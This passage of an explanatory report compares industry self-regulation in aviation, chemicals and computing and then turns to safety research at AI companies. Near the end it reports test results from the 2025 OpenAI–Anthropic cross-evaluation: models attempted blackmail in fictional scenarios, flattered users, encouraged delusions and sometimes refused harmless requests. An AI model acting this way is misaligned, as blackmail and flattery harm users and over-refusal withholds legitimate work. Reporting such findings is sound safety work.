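2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may telephone the reporter to ask questions. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back to the reporter without keeping a copy. It removes the names of people and companies from the report, along with other details that could identify the reporter.
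4. NASA adds reports to a public database and publishes lessons from them in a monthly bulletin. Airlines use both to warn and train their crews.

The stamped strip is the pilot's proof of having reported a mistake. Suppose a pilot drifts 400 feet from the assigned altitude and a controller notices. The FAA may investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot reported the mistake to NASA within ten days. This protection applies only if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot had not committed another violation in the previous five years. It does not cover mistakes that show a lack of competence, or crimes and accidents, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

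People in aviation have sent well over a million and a half reports to NASA's safety reporting system. This shows that they trust the system, but it doesn't measure how much safer the system has made flying. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports of near collisions could mean that more occurred or that more pilots reported them. NASA also cannot order an airline to change anything.

Flying became far safer. The oil spill commission notes that major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew ten- to twentyfold, so the risk per flight fell by a factor of roughly 30 to 75. But part of that improvement came before 1976, and jet engines, better radar and better training all contributed.

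### Pooling flight data

Pilots can report only what they notice. In the 1990s American airlines began to collect data routinely from the recorders on ordinary flights. These data show, for example, how often crews approach a runway too fast. In 2007 the FAA and the airlines started to pool them with safety reports in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, holds the data. An airline can compare itself with the industry as a whole but cannot look up a named competitor, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone. Within about ten years the programme had more than 40 member airlines, which accounted for 99 per cent of American airline operations.

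A joint team of regulators, airlines and manufacturers uses these data to choose safety measures. It formed in the late 1990s to cut the risk of death on commercial flights by 80 per cent in ten years, and the FAA puts the fall at 83 per cent. The FAA helped to run the programme, however, and some of the fall may be due to better warning systems that new aircraft would have had anyway. Still, airlines that compete for the same passengers shared data on nearly every flight. They could do so partly because an airline gains little commercially from knowing how often a rival's pilots land too fast.

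Aviation regulators also relied on the industry to check itself, with less success. Employees of manufacturers such as Boeing approve some technical data on the FAA's behalf. In 2011, the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill praised this as a good way to share experts. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress then tightened the FAA's control over these employees.

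### Responsible Care

The leak at the Bhopal plant of Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In American polls, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The Canadian industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

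Members had to follow ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have programmes, not to achieve particular results. For example, a company had to reduce waste continually, but it could meet this requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but in the first decade it never expelled one for failing to follow the codes.

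King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme to test two views of self-regulation. The first is that members improve even without penalties, because leading companies embarrass the laggards, teach them better methods and change their values. The second is that dirty companies join to hide among cleaner ones, and members adopt the codes without carrying them out.

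King and Lenox used the emissions data that American plants must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what was normal for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

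As a simplified example, suppose a plant would normally emit 50 units but emits 70. Its score is 20, and a higher score means a dirtier plant. If the company's only other plant is a third as large and scores −20, the company's score is 10 (¾ × 20 − ¼ × 20). If that falls to 4 the next year, the company has improved by 6 relative to its industry. King and Lenox compared such improvements at members and non-members, allowing for differences in size, public visibility and other characteristics.

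Companies that joined the programme were larger and better known than the rest, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members improved no faster than they had before the programme began.

The negative effect is less certain than the lack of a positive one. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that test could detect little because it relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The programme may also have done some good by leading activists and regulators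 to press non-members harder, which a comparison with non-members would hide. Economists later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent, using plant records from 1988 to 2001 and adjusting for which companies chose to join.

King and Lenox suggested that the companies were protecting their shared reputation rather than the air and water, and that an association can improve a reputation by changing what people think. The programme may have done this. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after a major crisis in the industry, an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others, and that this harm lessened once the industry had set up its new institution.

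Accidents may be an exception to the poor results. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Li and Khanna, in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, list their work among the studies in which self-regulation improved members' performance. Companies may try harder to prevent explosions than emissions because an explosion can destroy their own plant and make the news.

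### Adding outside certification

From 2005 the association required members to have outsiders certify that they were following the programme. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare emissions at members' plants with those at other chemical plants before and after the change. They detected no average effect of certification on emissions.

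Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant average effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But the two studies measured different outcomes, and neither found evidence that certification worked as its supporters had hoped. One likely reason is that certifiers mainly examined a company's management system, and a company can have the right procedures and still pollute.

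The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still runs the Responsible Care programme. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member plants undergo outside audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 per cent since 2017. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell whether the programme contributed to that fall.

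### What separates the three cases

| | Nuclear power (INPO) | Aviation (reporting system and pooled data) | Chemicals (Responsible Care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared liability | Owners help pay for one another's accidents and share a reputation | Airlines share a reputation | Companies share a reputation |
| Inspection | Peers visit every two years | The FAA inspects airlines separately | Self-assessment, with outside certification from 2005 |
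| Sanctions | Low grades, higher premiums and, through the NRC, shutdown | The FAA can fine airlines and suspend licences | Expulsion, unused in the first decade |
| Protection for reporters | Companies' reports are confidential, but workers have sometimes faced retaliation | Individuals have written protection from FAA penalties | No comparable scheme |
| Same customers | Mostly not in 1979, more so after deregulation | Yes | Often |

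Sanctions probably matter most. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. Rees had called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and INPO needed the NRC's help at Peach Bottom. The results of certification in chemicals suggest that inspection achieves little if companies that perform badly face few consequences. Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which summarises King's later views, adds that effective programmes need a forum where members can revise the rules.

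A shared reputation is a weaker motive than shared liability, because a company can protect its reputation by advertising or joining a respectable programme without reducing its share of the cost of an accident. Chemical companies had the weaker motive and no strong regulator behind their programme, so it is not surprising that members did so little about emissions.

Companies that compete for customers can still share safety information. Airlines compete fiercely and still pool flight data, and nuclear utilities continued to share operating experience after deregulation made some of them competitors. A bigger obstacle arises when safety information also reveals how to build a better product. The oil spill commission thought a body like INPO would be harder to run for offshore drilling because oil companies use more varied technology and might not want rivals' inspectors to see it. Some developers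 of new nuclear reactors also want to protect their designs, and INPO's executive vice president, Jeff Place, said in January 2026 that it was negotiating nondisclosure agreements with them (Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). AI developers are in a similar position, since they sell to the same customers and a report on how a model failed may reveal how they trained it.

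None of these arrangements can pass on a warning that an employee is afraid to give. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, researchers surveyed its crew for the rig's owner. They rated the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management, but 46 per cent of the crew members surveyed said some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

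## Codes of ethics and individual duties in computing and AI

In the 1970s, engineering societies told their members to put public safety ahead of an employer's wishes. Computing societies have written similar duties for people who build software and, later, AI, but have had less power to enforce them. The oldest of these codes comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), founded in 1947. According to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*, ACM issued guidelines on conduct in 1966 and adopted its first code in 1972. Codes of that period mostly listed violations and threatened to punish them, as Kremer explains in *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*. ACM's 1992 *Code of Ethics* contained 24 "imperatives" for every member, and ACM rewrote it in 2018.

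### Who the codes bind and what they require

ACM (2018) wrote its current code of ethics for all computing professionals, including students, but only ACM's members commit to following it. In an opening letter, ACM's president called the code "a contract among ourselves as professionals", which is close to Michael Davis's view of a code as an agreement among colleagues.

The code puts the public good first. Computing professionals must report any sign of a risk that might cause harm, and they may need to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. They should check their facts before reporting, because a mistaken report can also cause harm. They should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it often or not deploy it.

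The code is less useful to someone who wants to share safety knowledge with a rival. Under the code, professionals should teach the public about the limits and weaknesses of computer systems, and review one another's work. But they must respect trade secrets and keep confidential information to themselves, unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code. Even then, they may disclose it only to "appropriate authorities".

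An engineer might find that a ten-minute time limit has made a model look safer than it is. She can tell anyone that short time limits may hide dangerous skills, since that is a general lesson. But an honest mistake breaks no rule, so she cannot show her employer's results to a friend at a rival company. If her managers knew about the flaw and published the old result anyway, they would be making a misleading claim, which the code forbids. She could then report it to the authorities, but still not to her friend. The electrical engineers' code of 1912 made much the same distinction between general lessons and an employer's data.

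Under one clause, when a system becomes part of society's infrastructure and lacks proper standards of care, computing professionals "have a duty to ensure they are developed". The most widely used AI models arguably fit that description. Safety staff at competing companies could therefore cite the clause as a further reason to write standards together, although it does not release them from their confidentiality obligations.

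ACM and the IEEE Computer Society also wrote a code for software engineers, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which both approved late in 1998. It was meant as the standard for teaching and practising software engineering, and it covers all software engineers, whether or not they belong to either society. Its eight principles, published in ACM's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*, list the public first and clients and employers second.

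The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, adopted ACM's code almost word for word in January 2019, mainly changing "computing professional" to "AI professional". AAAI describes the code as the conscience of "the AI profession", but it added nothing about how to test a model for dangerous skills or when to warn other developers about a result.

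### What happens to violators

ACM can discipline only its own members and those of its special interest groups. Under ACM's enforcement procedures, a person normally has 180 days to complain about a member. The chair of the ethics committee decides whether to pursue the complaint. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include bans on publishing with ACM. If a contested case goes to the full Council, at least three-quarters of its members must vote for a penalty.

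ACM may also decline a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in the matter, or if a court or government is already dealing with it. Many disputes about the safety of an AI model would probably meet one of these conditions.

In June 2021 ACM's Council voted unanimously to revoke the membership of Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. Communications of the ACM's *Upholding ACM's Principles* describes how he undermined peer review at at least three conferences. In one case, he gave a student the reviewers' names and scores for the student's own paper, and had the student draft comments for the reviewers to post. He then pressed the student to publish despite the student's warning that the results might be wrong. ACM also banned Li from publishing in its journals and conference proceedings until 2036.

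A ban like that can seriously damage an academic's career. But if ACM expelled an engineer for approving a misleading safety test, she could still keep working at her AI company. Li's case also concerned research integrity, not product safety. ACM generally keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often it has acted on a safety complaint. According to another article in Communications of the ACM, some people argue that ACM should disclose more of its findings.

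### Why licensing software engineers failed

A licence would have given these duties more force. Since 1937, Texas had required anyone who used the title "engineer" professionally to hold a licence. In June 1998 the state's engineering board began to license software engineers as a separate group. Opponents feared that companies would leave the state, but a 1999 bill to suspend the new licences died in committee.

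Donald Bagert, who had advised the board, reported in Communications of the ACM that 44 software engineers held Texas licences in May 2002. He thought the scheme had gone smoothly partly because Texas waived the usual exams for people with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree. In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, also published in Communications of the ACM, two professors at the university concluded that four years of licensing had had "practically no effect". They had been sceptical from the start, but the small number of licences supports their conclusion.

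ACM opposed licensing, which its Council called "premature" in May 1999. In June 2000 it withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee had become too closely associated with licensing. According to Communications of the ACM, candidates would have to study subjects such as thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, which had little to do with their work. The public would also take a licence as a promise that its holder could produce reliable software, and ACM thought the field was too immature for such a promise.

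An ACM task force led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson reached the same conclusion about safety-critical software. They explained in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM) that the usual licensing exemption for company employees would have covered almost everyone who wrote such software. Examiners also had no agreed body of knowledge to test. An IEEE committee was trying to write one but had deliberately left out the specialized knowledge needed to build safety-critical systems.

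The format of the exams made this harder. Examiners used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had brought legal challenges over subjective marking. Updating an exam typically took three years. The task force also worried about lawsuits. Courts had refused to treat software engineers' mistakes as malpractice because their profession was not licensed. If licensing changed that, juries and insurers might decide what counted as good engineering.

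Several of these objections were about the difficulty of writing down what a competent person knows, which an exam requires. In software, much of this knowledge was disputed or soon out of date. AI safety has the same problem. For example, an exam written in 2023 would probably have had little on how to keep AI agents inside a test environment.

The United States introduced a national licensing exam in software engineering in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings. NCEES, the council that sets American engineering exams, discontinued it after April 2019. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE (2018). Tim Miller, who ran the exams, said it was hard to get people to take an exam if state boards did not regulate the profession.

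The exemption for company employees cannot be the whole explanation, because it also covered chemical engineers in industry. Software engineers also had to pass the general engineering exam first, and IEEE-USA InSight notes that many competent ones had not studied the subjects it covered. A supporter of licensing wrote in Communications of the ACM that 40 states required a licence for certain software engineers, but these rules applied to people who offered their services directly to the public.

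AI has revived the idea of licensing. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a law journal article that proposes requiring AI engineers to hold a licence to build commercial products. They would also be expected to work together on technical standards and police their own profession. If the rule covered company employees, it would avoid the main gap in the Texas scheme. But examiners would still have to decide what a competent AI engineer knows, and a code that bound employees of rival companies could raise competition law questions.

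### Does reading the ACM code change decisions?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers who had at least five years' experience. Only 39 of the developers already knew that ACM had a code. The researchers asked each participant to imagine joining a company as its lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

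Participants then went through 11 scenarios in random order, choosing between two actions in each or saying they were unsure. Some scenarios came from questions programmers had posted online, such as how much data to collect about users. One, based on a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber, offered a choice between copying work data to a personal drive and staying late at the office. Another was about writing software to cheat a test, as Volkswagen had done to make its diesel cars seem cleaner.

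The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The result was the same after the researchers excluded two students who had spent little time on the background page and had not opened the full code.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the scenario about the responsibility to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 59 per cent of those who did not. By a rough calculation, the true figure for those who saw the code could be anywhere from 31 points higher to 6 points lower than for the others. Some scenarios also left little room for the code to help. For example, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late at the office.

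The comparison group had just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the code added to a general appeal to ethics. Davis thinks a code helps when a boss presses people to act badly and their colleagues have agreed to refuse, but the participants had no real boss or colleagues of this kind. The study is a good reason to doubt that showing people a code just before a decision changes much, but it does not show the effect of years of training or of a code that an employer enforces. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

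Knowing about a real scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students and 42 of the 105 professionals. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the students who knew the story may have differed in other ways and also knew which answer looked bad. Still, it suggests that people may learn more from accounts of real failures than from a list of duties. If so, reports such as Anthropic's account of its 2026 incidents could influence staff at other companies as well as inform them.

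### What medicine has that AI lacks

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, cited a research review which found that merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. By 2019, companies, governments and other groups had issued at least 84 statements of AI principles, and many resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that AI lacked four things that help such principles work in medicine: a common aim, a professional history, proven methods and accountability.

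Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and owe the patient a legal duty. AI developers had no equivalent, and in Mittelstadt's view they and their companies owed their main duty to shareholders. By 2026, safety staff at rival companies seemed to share the aim of preventing catastrophic harm, and some worked on it together. But their employers still controlled what they could share, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers showed. Medicine may also be too demanding a comparison. Engineers have no patients and mostly work for companies, yet their professional societies agreed to put public safety first.

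Medicine has also had centuries to learn from its failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 set rules for experiments on people after Nazi atrocities. In 2019 AI had had no comparable turning point, and its developers came from fields with different habits and obligations. They still do, but the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 gave them some shared history. But the lessons Anthropic drew were about its own procedures, not duties an engineer would take to her next job.

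AI developers have made more progress on methods. Mittelstadt complained that words like "fairness" hid disagreements, and that developers were left to interpret such words as they saw fit. The EU's Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act, is much more specific. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. But these methods are hardly proven in the way Mittelstadt meant. For example, Anthropic missed an incident when it searched for past ones.

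Accountability has changed most, but mainly for companies. Under SB 53, a California law, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own published safety framework. Only companies with revenue above $500 million count as large, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules since August 2026. An engineer who does careless safety work could lose her job, but she has no professional licence that could be revoked. Mittelstadt proposed introducing licences first for people who build high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

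### Protection for employees who speak up

The BART engineers lost their jobs for acting on their duty to the public. Departing OpenAI staff risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, if they refused to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, refused to sign even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

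On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies knew a great deal about their systems' risks but had only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, in their view, because these laws focus on illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The letter asked companies to:

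- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not punish critics through their equity
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let current and former staff raise concerns publicly
- not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The last request went well beyond the ACM code, which allows people to disclose confidential evidence only to the authorities. Two months later, two members of Congress questioned the company about its whistleblower protections (Orrick, *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses*, 2024).

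California has since turned part of this into law. As Kodama and Chen explain, SB 53 protects California staff who assess or manage risks at a frontier developer if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such risks include AI systems that help make biological weapons or escape their developers' control. Developers cannot use contracts to block these reports. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

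California law also protects workers in any job who report a suspected breach of state or federal law. This helps address the letter's complaint about risks that were not illegal, because a large developer now violates SB 53 if it misleads the public about catastrophic risks or breaks its own safety framework.

SB 53 protects risk staff who report a danger to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers and certain colleagues at their own company. It does not cover reports to journalists or to safety staff at other companies. The engineer with the flawed test could report managers who published a result they knew was wrong, but SB 53 would not protect her if she warned a rival using the same program. The rival would find out only if her company or the government passed on the warning.

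Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. Meta did not sign. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has given enforceable protection to AI employees whose contracts fall under EU law. It would not normally cover a researcher employed in San Francisco.

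American whistleblower protections could also shrink. In December 2025, Transparency International U.S. (2025) published a letter in which a coalition opposed any federal measure that would override state AI laws and warned that such a measure would endanger whistleblowers. Kodama and Chen advise employees to consult a lawyer before reporting anything, even internally.

### Individual duties and company responsibility

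Mittelstadt also objected that codes of ethics draw attention to unethical individuals and away from the companies and business models behind their decisions. Large teams build AI systems, so a failure can rarely be traced to one person. With a code in place, a company could set an impossible launch date and then blame the engineer who approved a rushed test. At Volkswagen, software engineers told their managers they objected to the cheating software but did not report it to the authorities. Their failure to report it might violate a code, but the managers had heard the objections and could have stopped the cheating.

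Defenders of codes can reply that a code gives employees power as well as blame. McNamara and colleagues list, as one benefit of a code, that it gives employees a reason to refuse unethical work. ACM's code also covers managers, who must set policies consistent with it and avoid creating processes that tend to lead to violations. A manager who left no time to rerun the flawed test could therefore be at fault too.

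This reply is convincing only if the company needs the engineer's approval or faces consequences for ignoring her. ACM can expel a manager who is a member, but it has no power over the company. SB 53 deals with this better by combining the two kinds of duty. It makes the company liable for breaking its safety framework and protects the engineer if she reports the breach. Her sense of duty still matters, because she may be the only person who knows a test was flawed and is willing to say so. But a vaguely worded framework might leave her with no breach to report.

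## Publications, shared tools and staff moving between AI companies

California law protects an AI engineer who reports a danger to the authorities, but not one who warns a rival company. Even so, a good deal of safety knowledge has passed between rivals without any formal agreement, through researchers publishing papers, companies releasing their testing software, and people changing jobs. Publication was easiest in the 2010s, when AI companies had few products to protect.

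### Open publication in the 2010s

In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and colleagues from Google, OpenAI and two universities published a list of practical safety problems for the field to work on. A year later Paul Christiano of OpenAI and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind published a training method in which people compare two examples of a system's behaviour and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the system to behave in ways that this model scores highly. Researchers presented such work at open conferences, and from 2018 they could post unfinished ideas on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety research.

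*AI safety* (2020), a survey of publications over the previous 20 years, found strong growth in technical safety research. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, contributed the most. The survey also raised the possibility that some organisations were already choosing not to publish in certain areas.

Christiano's method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, turned out to be worth a lot of money. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that researchers first developed it for safety, but that it also makes models more helpful. Companies later trained their chatbots with it. Anyone deciding whether to publish a safety method now has reason to wonder whether it will also improve a rival's product.

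### Publication limits at Google DeepMind

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. The article quoted a current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

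A rival may well release a new model during a paper's six-month delay. DeepMind also held some papers back because of what they showed. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions work in which Google's own models performed worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. OpenAI could have used the second kind to fix its models, but that knowledge was wasted unless someone at Google shared it privately. But the rules applied to generative AI research in general, and there are no public figures for how many safety papers they delayed.

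### How much the companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected generative AI research that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It found 383 papers on safety and reliability from the companies and 795 from the universities. It also counted all of each company's generative AI research, dividing the credit for joint papers so that a company with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half a paper.

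| Company | Generative AI papers, 2020 to March 2025 | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |

Google DeepMind published about 15 times as many papers as OpenAI or Anthropic, but other researchers cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers more often on average. In safety research, each of the three companies had more citations than any of the six universities studied, so the field would lose a lot if even one of the companies stopped publishing. The citation figures are rough. Strauss and colleagues think their data omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters.

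They also found signs that research output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The decline came before the Financial Times reported the new rules. Competition may have caused it, but DeepMind had also taken on the Gemini models by then, which probably left its researchers less time to write papers.

Delaney and colleagues looked only at technical work on building safe systems and found 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about making models behave reliably on unusual inputs and 9 about testing for dangerous capabilities. None was about how to control a model that might not share its developer's aims. A count of papers cannot show whether the companies neglected that problem or worked on it without publishing.

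A more recent count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), covers 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 from Anthropic and 233 DeepMind papers. The share about safety rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because an AI model sorted the items by title alone, and Anthropic's share may have fallen only because the company began to post more about its products.

Companies publish least about what happens after they release a model. Only 4 per cent of the company papers that Strauss and colleagues collected dealt with risks such as misinformation and persuasion or with sensitive uses such as medicine and finance. Outside researchers mostly lack the records that companies have of how millions of people use their models.

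### Why companies keep safety research to themselves

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic wrote that companies like theirs leave much of their research on testing alignment unpublished or publish it after significant delays. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, said in July 2025 that most of that company's safety work went unpublished. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes him and several other current and former employees, and suggests reasons why safety work goes unpublished.

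One reason is commercial, since some safety research makes a model more useful, as human feedback did. The essay also suggests motives that companies would be less likely to admit. A company might keep a method secret to comply with future regulations sooner than its rivals, or because publishing an expensive method would lead critics to ask why the company had not adopted it. The essay calls this "safety hoarding" and acknowledges that it is partly speculative.

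Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people who worked on self-driving cars and found that the interviewees treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One called crash data "the new gold". Some also worried that the way a company labelled its data would reveal how it had designed its software. But self-driving car companies need to convince regulators that their cars are safe before they can sell rides, so safety knowledge is probably worth more to them than to AI developers.

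A reader of the essay reasonably objected that customers will pay for a model that does not delete files by mistake, but have little reason to pay extra for one that is slightly less likely to cause a global catastrophe. The lower risk benefits everyone, including people who buy from a rival. In von Hippel's model of know-how trading, exclusive knowledge about catastrophic risks should therefore be worth little. But the same research often applies to both ordinary failures and catastrophic risks. For example, a method that stops a model from secretly using a company's computers for its own purposes would prevent an everyday nuisance and perhaps a catastrophe.

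Security is another reason not to publish some research, because criminals can also read about a reliable way around a model's safeguards. Delaney and colleagues thought interpretability research was relatively safe to publish but some research on resisting attacks was not. Some people also worry that future models will learn to misbehave by training on papers about AI misbehaviour.

Concern about publicity may also discourage companies from publishing safety research. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution. Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, who still worked there, said OpenAI published most of its research on such risks and that he felt no pressure, though he thought his experience might be unusual. A researcher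 at Anthropic described a policy of publishing safety research even when it hurt the company commercially, though not a policy of publishing everything. One reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* recalled that news articles vilified Claude after Anthropic reported that it had blackmailed people in tests.

Many findings probably go unpublished for duller reasons, such as the time it takes to write a good paper.

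Some of these reasons apply less to competitors than to the public. Security is a good reason to keep an attack from the public, but not from a rival whose model has the same weakness. Bad publicity is also much less of a risk if a company tells only its competitors. Companies could deal with both problems by sharing findings confidentially, but the commercial problem would remain. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* proposes a network of people from different organisations who share findings freely and promise not to use them to make models more capable. That would help with research that is both useful and risky, provided their employers also kept the promise.

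### The OpenAI–Anthropic evaluation of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) described this as the first major such exercise between AI companies.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All were already on the market, and the testers used the same interface as outside programmers. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters that run outside its models because they would have interfered with the tests, so ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude had more protection than the results suggest. The safety behavior the models had learned in training remained in place.

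For its largest test, Anthropic had one copy of Claude invent a situation and play the user in a conversation with the model being tested. Another copy scored the conversation. The scores for harmful requests came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones.

| Tester | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
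| Anthropic | Refusing harmless requests | o3 did this in about 4% of conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Anthropic | Blackmail in a fictional scenario | o3 tried it in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores |
| OpenAI | Answering factual questions without web access | Claude models declined up to 70%, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more errors |
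| OpenAI | Deception and sabotage in 13 scenarios, with 100 runs of each | Almost no difference between the two companies' models |

Anthropic found no model from either company to be "egregiously misaligned", though all of them did something worrying in at least some tests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. When simulated users described delusions, some models advised them to get help at first but later encouraged the delusions.

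By most of Anthropic's measures, o3 was as good as or better than Claude. But o3 had no such advantage in a second set of automated tests for ways to get harmful answers out of each model. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

### What each company learned about its own tests

In OpenAI's tests, Claude seemed slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers. Staff who read the answers concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader. In one example, a landlord who disliked children and disabled people asked what to tell applicants instead of admitting this. The grader passed Claude Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Claude Opus 4, which told the landlord to judge every applicant by the same legal criteria, such as credit history. The grader made such mistakes with all the models, but more often with Claude.

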